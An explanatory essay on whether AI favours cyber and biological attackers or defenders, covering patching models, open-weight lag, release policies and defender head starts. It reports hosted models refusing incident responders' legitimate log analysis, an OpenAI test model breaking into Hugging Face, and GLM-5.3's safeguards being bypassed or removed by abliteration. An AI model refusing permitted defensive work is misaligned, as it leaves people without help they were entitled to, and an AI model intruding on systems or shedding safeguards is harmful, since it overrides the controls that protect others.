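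The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, they put the chance of an outbreak at 0.3%. At 25% success it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. These answers roughly fit a fixed risk of 0.2% unrelated to beginners' skill, plus a risk that is 0.1% at 5% success and grows in proportion to the success rate, which gives totals of 0.7% and 1.2% for the two higher cases. So the forecasters seem to think that most of today's risk comes from sources other than beginners with chatbots, but that beginners could become the larger source.

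If 700 million people use AI for a year without an AI-assisted catastrophe, the average user's p is unlikely to be above about 4 in a billion. The forecasts imply a much lower p. Even if those 700 million people accounted for the whole 0.2%, p would be about 3 in a trillion, and another 100 million similar users would add about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk.

That holds only while the models leave most users unable to carry out an attack. The number of users can grow at most about elevenfold before it includes everyone alive, but p could grow a thousandfold. In Righetti's AI scenario, about 20 in a billion capable members of the general public would attempt an attack in a given year, and a fifth of the attempts would start an epidemic, so p is about 4 in a billion. Even with no new users, the yearly risk would be about 94% if one widely used model made all 700 million users capable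 and nothing else stopped them.

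## If attackers and defenders get the same AI, who gains?

If a widely used model gave its users the skill to carry out an attack, defenders would have the same model. Which side gains depends on how the two sides' abilities combine, and even simple formulas for this give different answers.

### Ratios and differences

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, formulas that turn the attacker's effort a and the defender's effort d into the attacker's chance of winning. One common version depends on the ratio of the two:

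chance of success = a / (a + d)

If a is 1 and d is 2, the attacker wins a third of the time. Doubling both gives 2/6, which is still a third. Another version depends on the difference:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here, doubling both values from a = 1 and d = 2 to a = 2 and d = 4 cuts the attacker's chance from 27% to 12%, because the defender's lead grows from 1 to 2. If the attacker started with a lead of 1 instead, doubling would raise the attacker's chance from 73% to 88%.

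AI might also add the same amount to both sides instead of multiplying what they have.

| | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| Start (a = 1, d = 2) | 33% | 27% |
| Double both (2 and 4) | 33% | 12% |
| Add 10 to both (11 and 12) | 48% | 27% |

Giving both sides the same AI can help the defender, help the attacker or change nothing. A tool that makes people more productive in proportion to their skill works like doubling. An agent that does the whole job works more like adding, since a beginner gets about as much from it as an expert does. Agents now do more and more of the work, so adding may be the better description, but this is a guess.

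### Armies, missiles and software flaws

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines specific kinds of attack instead of choosing a general formula. Military writers often describe the balance as a fixed ratio, such as three attackers for every defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the ratio stays the same however large the two forces are, and built simple models to test that assumption.

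Their first model is an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for one division per side, and the attacker needs twice as many troops as the defender to break through at a crossing. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker sends a full division to as many crossings as it can.

| Divisions on each side | Defenders at each crossing | Crossings attacked | Divisions that break through |
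|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row. As both grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit thinly held crossings, but the defender benefits later, when it can hold all ten properly. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their example is France in 1940, which had fortified only part of its eastern frontier, partly because of the cost. Germany attacked where the fortifications stopped.

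They found the same pattern for secret software flaws. In a simple version, each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones that the defender missed:

share of flaws only the attacker finds = x(1 − x)

Suppose attackers and defenders use the same AI, and each side independently finds a share x of all flaws. The share that attackers find and defenders miss is then x(1 − x). This is 9% when x is 0.1, 25% when x is 0.5, and 9% again when x is 0.9. In this model, better tools for both sides help attackers until defenders can find half of all flaws, and help defenders after that.

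Garfinkel and Dafoe cite earlier research suggesting that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find. That would put the software of the time on the left of the curve, where better tools help attackers. Current AI models have presumably moved software to the right, but we don't know how far because nobody can count undiscovered flaws.

If both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. If each side finds a share x of the flaws, and the correlation between their finds is c, the share that only the attacker finds is (1 − c)x(1 − x). A correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the worst case from 25%, the figure with no correlation, to 12.5%. This is an argument for giving defenders the same model that attackers have, rather than a different one that is equally good.

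The formula counts flaws, but an attacker may need only one. If a system has 100 flaws and x is 0.9, the attacker almost certainly has at least one that the defender missed. The chance is still 63% when x is 0.99, and about 10% when x is 0.999. Some attacks need several flaws at once, which makes the defender's job easier. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear site, used four secret flaws in Windows.

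The defender's eventual advantage also depends on being able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship under missile attack can do this. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target and both sides fire equal numbers, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. More missiles on both sides would then always favour the attacker. They think defenders might eventually be able to fill the air around a target with drones, but leave that case open.

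### What the software model assumes about patching

In the software model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, the defender has to write a patch and users have to install it, which some do months later or never. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear.

We can add this to the formula. Let q be the share of systems that have the patch by the time the attacker strikes. The average share of flaws that an attacker can use against a system is then:

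x(1 − qx)

| Chance of finding each flaw (x) | Everyone has patched | Half have patched | A third have patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 49.5% | 63% |

If half or fewer of the systems have the patch in time, better AI for both sides keeps helping attackers, however good it gets. Garfinkel and Dafoe's favorable result for defenders therefore holds only if most users install patches before attackers strike, and a better flaw-finding model does not make that more likely.

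### A race measured in weeks

Time matters too, because a patch that arrives after the attack is of little use. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled the contest as a race in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, or wait for a patch and work backwards from it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then install the patch over about nine weeks, based on the 63 days that organisations in the software sector take on average to fix a flaw.

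Each step has a weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model in use. If that chance is k, the step takes 1/k weeks on average. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the attacker has a 31% chance of finding the flaw and then a 26% chance of writing the exploit, which takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks. Doing the same for three of the models, with one flaw and no working backwards from patches, gives:

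| AI model that both sides use | Weeks to a working attack | Weeks to a released patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 7 | 10 |

Both sides get much faster, but the attacker moves from slightly behind to clearly ahead.

Landolt and colleagues measured the defender's welfare in units of damage, where one unit is the damage an exploit does in a week if nobody has the patch. When both sides upgraded together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where everyone runs hard to stay in the same place.

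They conclude that defenders benefit from a lead over attackers, not from both sides having better models. But the waiting times suggest a second cause. The newer models improved more at attacking than at defending, especially at writing exploits, so giving both sides the same model helped attackers more. A future model unusually good at writing and testing patches could produce a better result for defenders, even if everyone got it on the same day.

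In the next calculation, defenders had Mythos Preview while attackers still had Opus 4.6. This raised the defender's welfare to −9.47 and lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Given the waiting times above, the patch would now come out after 10 weeks and the attack after 12.

Landolt and colleagues then calculated how long a developer should keep the new model from attackers if each week of delay also has a downside for the developer. The answer was 24 weeks, which raised welfare by 3.48 compared with releasing the model to everyone at once.

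The 168-day lead depends on the model's assumptions and is not a recommendation. With one flaw in the model instead of two, the best lead was 84 days. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited lead comes out best. They estimated the weekly success rates by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five kinds of expert, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. When they varied the rates to reflect disagreements among the five, some early lead was best in 80% to 95% of runs. But one model may make the same mistakes in all five roles, so the disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

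The model also gives early access to every defender and to no attacker. In practice, only some defenders get it. But Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that the large American firms with early access discovered and fixed more flaws before attackers used them.

Finally, AI in the model has no effect on how fast users install patches. Even if AI did every other step perfectly for both sides, at one week per step, an attacker would still do 6 units of damage through a single flaw before everyone had the patch. If all users installed it within a week, the damage would fall to 2 units. Under these assumptions, an AI tool that installed patches safely could do more good than another improvement in finding flaws.

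### AI agents against each other

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches on a commercial hacking-practice site. Two teams each had an identical vulnerable computer, one AI agent to defend it and another to attack the other team's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

The defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents gained access in 28.3%. But some fixes broke services that the computer was supposed to provide. The defenders fixed a flaw and kept the services up throughout in 23.9% of cases, and in 15.2% they also kept the attacker out.

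Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence on either of the stricter measures, but 46 teams were too few to show that the two were equal. The gap between 28.3% for attack and 23.9% for defence is consistent with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders, both figures being approximate. The defenders also had full control of their computers from the start, while the attackers had only a network address.

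The agents in those matches are now well out of date. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The network had stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers had not planted a way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

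Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test result is not evidence that a model could get past a capable security team, but noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The test measured only attack, not how much the same models would help a defender.

### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that asking whether AI favours attackers or defenders overlooks most organisations. A company like Google has a large security team and can put a new AI tool to work quickly, but what they call "trailing-edge organizations" run old software with few security staff and tend to spend money on security only after an attack. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and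 40% used two-factor authentication.

In the simple flaw model, this amounts to improving only one side. If the attacker's chance of finding a flaw rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the defender's stays at 0.1, the share of usable flaws rises from 9% to 81%.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. In the same year, attackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit company Equifax. Equifax had been told about the flaw they used and had patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application and didn't notice the attack for 76 days.

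Murphy and Stone think most small organisations escaped attack because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes it worth attacking organisations that previously weren't worth a hacker's time. Small organisations get some protection automatically, for instance when they use Apple's devices or Google's servers, but many also run their own software. Wider access to AI may harm these organisations even if it helps defenders on average.

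### The attacks of autumn 2026

In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. In theory, an attacker could have used them to take over a web server without a password, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. SC Media UK reported that by October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

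This was a partial success for defenders. They found the flaws first, and organisations rushed to install the patches, so installation times are less fixed than Landolt and colleagues' model assumes. People act quickly when a flaw is frightening enough, but it's harder to get them to hurry when they have already patched many others that year.

Most of the autumn's attacks did not require finding new flaws. On November 24 the NCSC published guidance, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on automated hacking tools such as ARTEX. These were originally legitimate tools for companies to test their own security, but criminals now run them cheaply on open models or through illegal resellers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers were using default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, rather than new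 or known flaws.

The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would bring more attacks on systems without the latest security updates. The weaknesses attackers used in the autumn were even more basic than missing updates. Nobody needs a frontier model to change a default password, so a lack of AI did not hold these defenders back. Attackers gained because AI let them check a very large number of systems to find the few with these weaknesses.

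The Japanese figures show how quickly attacks can increase. Companies there must report leaks of personal data within days, and the government published the totals in October. The monthly numbers come from *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, and the August and September figures for large leaks come from elbalad.news' *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026).

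| 2026 | Leaks reported | Leaks affecting more than a million people |
|---|---|---|
| August | 235 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 22 |

Reports per day rose about fivefold from September to October. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, points out that an attack on one cloud company can produce reports from many of its customers, so some of the increase may be double counting. The article says many of the leaks are thought to involve AI, which is weaker than saying investigators have traced them to AI.

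Access to AI can't be the whole explanation either, because attackers could use the same models against American companies. An analyst cited in TRT Haber's Turkish summary of *Financial Times* reporting found that Japan had about half as many reported cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. Perhaps Japanese companies had weaker defences, or attackers had started to concentrate on them.

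### More attacks or more damage?

The number of attacks is only one part of the harm they do:

damage = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

Suppose AI increases attempted attacks tenfold, but better defences halve the share that succeed. Suppose also that the new victims are mostly small firms, so the average loss falls to a fifth of what it was. There would be five times as many victims, but total damage would be unchanged. Without those two falls, damage would have risen tenfold.

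In Japan, large leaks grew at least as fast as small ones. The daily rate of leaks affecting more than a million people rose about eightfold between September and October, although from a small base of five in a month. But the number of leaked records is a poor measure of harm, since some people appear in several leaks and many will never lose money.

The British figures are harder to interpret. The counts below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

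| Year to August | Reports to the NCSC | Cases needing its help | "Nationally significant" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The table is poor evidence that serious cases fell. It shows reports rising by 6% and serious cases falling by more than half, but in April 2026 the head of the NCSC said that Britain was still dealing with four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That is about 200 a year, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 80, so the NCSC may have changed what it counts. The table also ends in August, just before the surge.

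Attackers can run into limits too. An American company that tried to pay its attackers got the reply "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently", according to TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*, which retells a Reuters report. AI had evidently sped up break-ins more than ransom collection. The delay limits the criminals' income more than the victims' losses, since a company loses money while its files are locked. Losses can also far exceed ransoms, as in the WannaCry attack, which cost over $4 billion but earned the attackers only about $250,000.

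Defending against attacks can also cause damage. TechRadar attributes a series of outages affecting banks and American air traffic control to organisations rushing out updates. These outages are part of the harm from AI-assisted attacks, but a count of successful attacks would miss them.

### Has the balance ever moved much?

Some people doubt that AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders for long, and history partly supports them. New weapons and software have usually reached both sides, each has adapted, and the gains have roughly cancelled out. Hacking tools are far better than in the 1990s, yet people still bank and shop online. The 6% rise in British reports, in a year when AI models improved very quickly, fits this view.

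But the balance between attack and defense has sometimes shifted a lot. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) gives the First World War as its main example. Machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a large advantage, but most analysts failed to notice, and the armies spent years in trenches that nobody had planned for. People may therefore miss such shifts, especially as they happen.

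If defenders need three years to catch up with a new kind of attack, attackers can do great damage in that time, though the long-run balance may look unchanged. Past hacking tools needed skilled people to run them, and Murphy and Stone argue that the shortage of such people protected most organisations. AI agents remove much of that limit, so the past is a weaker guide to their effects than it would be to those of another hacking tool.

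Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the effect of a new kind of weapon is harder to predict than the effect of having much more of an existing one, such as searches for software flaws. The effect of a new weapon depends on tactics that nobody has invented yet, while increases in an existing one follow more regular patterns, like the rise and fall in their models. Most of the attacks of autumn 2026 look like increases in existing kinds of attack.

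### Why biology may be different

A defender who finds a software flaw can write a patch, test it in hours and send it to every user at almost no cost. Finding a dangerous virus design protects nobody until someone develops a vaccine or drug, tests it on people, manufactures it and delivers it. In the patching formula, this is close to setting q at zero, so the attacker's opportunities simply grow with x. Publishing the finding as a warning could even help attackers.

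Defenders may also never be able to cover every threat. A program has a finite number of flaws, but the number of possible harmful viruses is vast. Because a virus copies itself, a single success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The evidence on this is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours the attacker and that AI may increase the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks, among other cases, for later work. Amodei has doubts about open models in biology because making a weapon is faster than building a defence.

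There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Biological attackers have to do slow physical work too, and they need laboratory skills and materials that a hacker doesn't. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and good masks, work against most airborne germs without anyone knowing which virus is coming, much as a fully manned border protects every crossing. If countries adopted these defences widely, they could come close to the full coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's models require. AI might make the defences cheaper, but people would still have to fit filters in millions of buildings.

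A head start would therefore have to be much longer in biology than in software. Regulators approved the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, roughly twice the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated for software. Most people in the world had not yet received a dose at that point.

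## Whom does withholding a model actually delay?

Keeping a model from attackers preserves a head start only until they build, steal or download another that is equally good. Withholding a model may therefore delay some people by years and others by weeks, and defenders could be delayed longest.

### Risk compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open model as the misuse it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search.

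Suppose criminals could use a new model to break into 100 companies a year. If they could already break into 90 of them with a model that anyone can download, releasing the new one adds 10 break-ins. Without that substitute, the release would add 100, although the new model is the same.

The order of releases matters too. If two laboratories have equally dangerous models and nobody else does, the first to publish adds 100 break-ins and the second adds none. Each laboratory may expect the other to publish soon and so consider its own release harmless.

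*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps that Kapoor and colleagues propose for assessing a release. The assessor specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The remaining steps are to give the evidence of added risk, assess how hard that risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the estimate.

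In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Based on experience with earlier tools, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Models could not yet write sophisticated attacks by themselves, and they expected the risk to change as models improved.

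### Cheaper training spreads old abilities and creates new ones

One possible substitute is a model that somebody else trains. This gets cheaper every year, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain with a simple formula. If a developer invests i dollars in computing, then:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ converts dollars into computing, and fₐ converts computing into performance. Both improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their computing per dollar about every two years, and that every nine months better algorithms halved the computing needed for one image-recognition test.

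Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about 3.6-fold a year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on that test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of about 3.8-fold a year.

Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences:

- **The access effect.** More people can afford a given ability. At 3.6-fold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost a little over $20 million in three years.
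- **The performance effect.** The same money buys a better model. A company that still spends $1 billion in three years' time can train something nobody could afford before.

The richest developers tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments concentrate their oversight on these developers, who could also use their better models to build defences before weaker models become dangerous.

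A richer developer's lead matters less when performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more to improve them gains almost nothing. Something similar may be true of capabilities that matter mainly when they reach a certain level. Once a cheap model can guide an attacker through every step of making a weapon, a better model in a laboratory helps only if someone can use it for defence.

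If a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget relied only on costs falling 3.6-fold a year, it would need about 22 months to match the leader's model. The best open models trail by much less. Either their developers spend more than a tenth as much as the leader, or they have other ways to catch up, such as distillation and more efficient training methods.

### How far behind are open models?

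*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent overall figure for how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was at 368.

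The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models seem to trail by more in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

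In July, AISI estimated the cybersecurity lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The gap hasn't necessarily widened again since, because AISI compared release dates, while Epoch counted back from October. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, roughly four to six months after the closed models it matched.

These figures describe the best open model on suitable hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's comparison of models people can run themselves. On one index, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points, the best that fits on a single server by 10, and the best for a single graphics chip by 23. A state with a data centre therefore faces a much shorter lag than a clinic with one server.

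The true distance to the frontier is also longer than these figures suggest, because they leave out models that laboratories keep private.

We can't tell from any of this how long a particular attacker has to wait. A criminal could buy access to a closed model through an illegal reseller long before an equally good open model exists, while a small charity might take a year to set up a model it could download today.

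### Three groups and their substitutes

Commey builds a model around these differences. It has three groups:

- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one.
- **Opportunistic adversaries** have few resources and act mainly when access is cheap and easy.
- **Distributed defenders** are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

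While a developer withholds its model, each group has some chance of finding an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant rate λ (lambda) per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having nothing after t years is e^(−λt). If immediate release would give the group a useful capability q, then by time t the release has added on average:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

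The release adds little to people who would probably have had a substitute by then anyway.

In one of Commey's examples, adversaries have a λ of 0.2 and defenders have a λ of 1.5, with q equal to 1 for both. After one year, release has added 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders, so it helps adversaries 3.7 times as much. If we swap the two rates, the result reverses:

| | Average wait for adversaries | Average wait for defenders | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
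|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries are slow | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversaries are fast | 8 months | 5 years | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The table omits opportunistic adversaries. They have hardly any substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and release adds nearly the full 1 to their capability in both cases. This can outweigh all the other effects. Even when sophisticated adversaries are fast, release adds 0.82 to defenders and about 1.22 to the two kinds of attacker combined. If a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's, release reduces total harm only if opportunists do less than about 60% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries.

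How useful the model is to each side also matters. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ of 2 against 0.5) but get five times as much out of the model. Release then adds slightly more to the adversaries than to the defenders (0.68 against 0.61).

When a group has several independent routes to a substitute for a withheld model, the rates at which those routes succeed add up. Suppose adversaries have a rate of 0.2 per year through theft, 0.5 through distillation and 0.8 through foreign releases, for a total of 1.5. If a developer made theft impossible, the average wait would rise only from 8 months to about 9, so a laboratory with perfect security may still delay adversaries very little. Stopping distillation as well would raise the wait to 15 months.

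The formula assumes each group finds its substitute independently. But a release like GLM-5.3 gives a state, a gang and a hospital a substitute on the same day. Any difference between them then comes from how soon each can use it. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such shared events.

### When is release better than withholding?

Commey shows that releasing a model can do less harm than withholding it if adversaries find substitutes faster than a threshold rate.

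Let H be all the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Commey counts later harm for less, using a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year, so harm a year from now counts for about 70% as much as harm today. Withholding only postpones the adversaries' access, so it prevents only part of H:

harm prevented = H × ρ / (λ + ρ)

When adversaries wait five years on average, withholding prevents 64% of H. When they wait eight months, it prevents 19%.

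Let G be the net gain from release, leaving those adversaries out. G is the benefit from better defence, privacy and competition, minus the harm from opportunistic misuse and from being unable to recall the weights. Release is better whenever G is larger than the harm from those adversaries that withholding would prevent.

If H is 100 and G is 40, release and withholding are equally good when λ is 0.525, which means adversaries take an average of about 1.9 years to find a substitute. Release is better if they would take less time than that, and withholding is better if they would take more.

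There may be no threshold. If G is below zero because opportunistic misuse outweighs the benefits, withholding is better even when every hostile state already has a substitute. If G is above 100, release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute. The argument that "our enemies have it anyway" is therefore not enough to decide whether to release a model.

### Four policies in 2,048 settings

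Commey then compared four policies by computer. A developer could keep control of the model, give it to selected defenders for up to two years before releasing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Commey varied 13 inputs, such as the adversaries' speed and the harm from opportunists, and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Share of settings where it was best |
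|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these figures are not odds. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights were best in 33.4%. Someone could therefore push the result a long way towards the answer they wanted just by choosing the ranges.

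The harm from opportunists affected whether controlled access was best much more than how quickly adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of settings when the harm from opportunists was low and in 38.2% when it was high. It was best in 25.3% of settings when adversaries found substitutes slowly (the lowest quarter of the range) and in 12.9% when they found them quickly.

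So the case for withholding may depend more on how much harm low-skilled people would do than on how quickly states catch up. Nobody has measured either, and Commey lists both among six missing quantities, along with the time defenders need to turn access into working protection.

### Vetting users

A developer can also try to widen access for some groups and not others, most directly by checking who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

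Vetting users loses much of its value once a downloadable model is nearly as good as the restricted one. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals, in which models attacked two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The gap was wider on the harder network, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model, compared with $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

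Restrictions can also hinder defenders who are responding to an attack. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model, under test with reduced safeguards, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that the hosted models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

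Commey suggests two remedies that don't require publishing a model's weights. A hosted provider could offer an emergency mode to identified incident responders, or organisations such as power companies could keep a vetted model ready on their own servers.

### Giving defenders a head start

With a defender-first release, the selected defenders have to finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders put protection in place at rate μ (mu) and the head start lasts τ (tau) years, the chance that a typical defender succeeds is:

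μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's main example has a μ of 2.5, or about five months on average, and a λ of 0.95 for adversaries, or just over a year. These rates give:

| Length of head start | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 20 weeks | 53% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No limit | 72% |

Waiting longer eventually stops helping because adversaries find their own substitutes. In another of Commey's cases, where defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one does no better.

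Two releases in 2026 roughly match the first two rows. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was long enough to find some problems, but probably too short for many organisations to fix them.

Anthropic tried a longer head start in April, when it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and not to the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's September report, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which had early access, fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The head start lasted about 20 weeks, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

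Mediafax also quotes a summary of a paper that compared 13 large American firms in the project with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or about 36 extra per firm each month. The increase was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because large firms have more in common with one another than with a typical Chinese technology company. But Anthropic chose the participants, and the paper counted disclosed flaws rather than installed patches.

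Each patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, and open-source developers often publish the fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A programme that finds thousands of flaws can therefore temporarily increase the danger unless updates reach users quickly.

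### Safeguards that people can remove

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop a state, which can retrain a downloaded copy. It may still stop someone who would give up after two refusals. Commey's main example assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the defensive benefit by 13%. If opportunists would otherwise do 100 units of harm and defenders would prevent 200, the safeguards avoid 62 units of harm, but defenders prevent 26 fewer units.

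That 62% is a guess, and experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that the figure can be much lower. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They also used abliteration, which edits the weights to weaken refusals. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

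If a model's safeguards can be removed, only one person needs the skill to do it, because that person can publish the altered copy. After that, a casual user needs only to find it.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is harder to undo than a trained refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which takes data, computing power and skill. It should therefore delay opportunists for longer.

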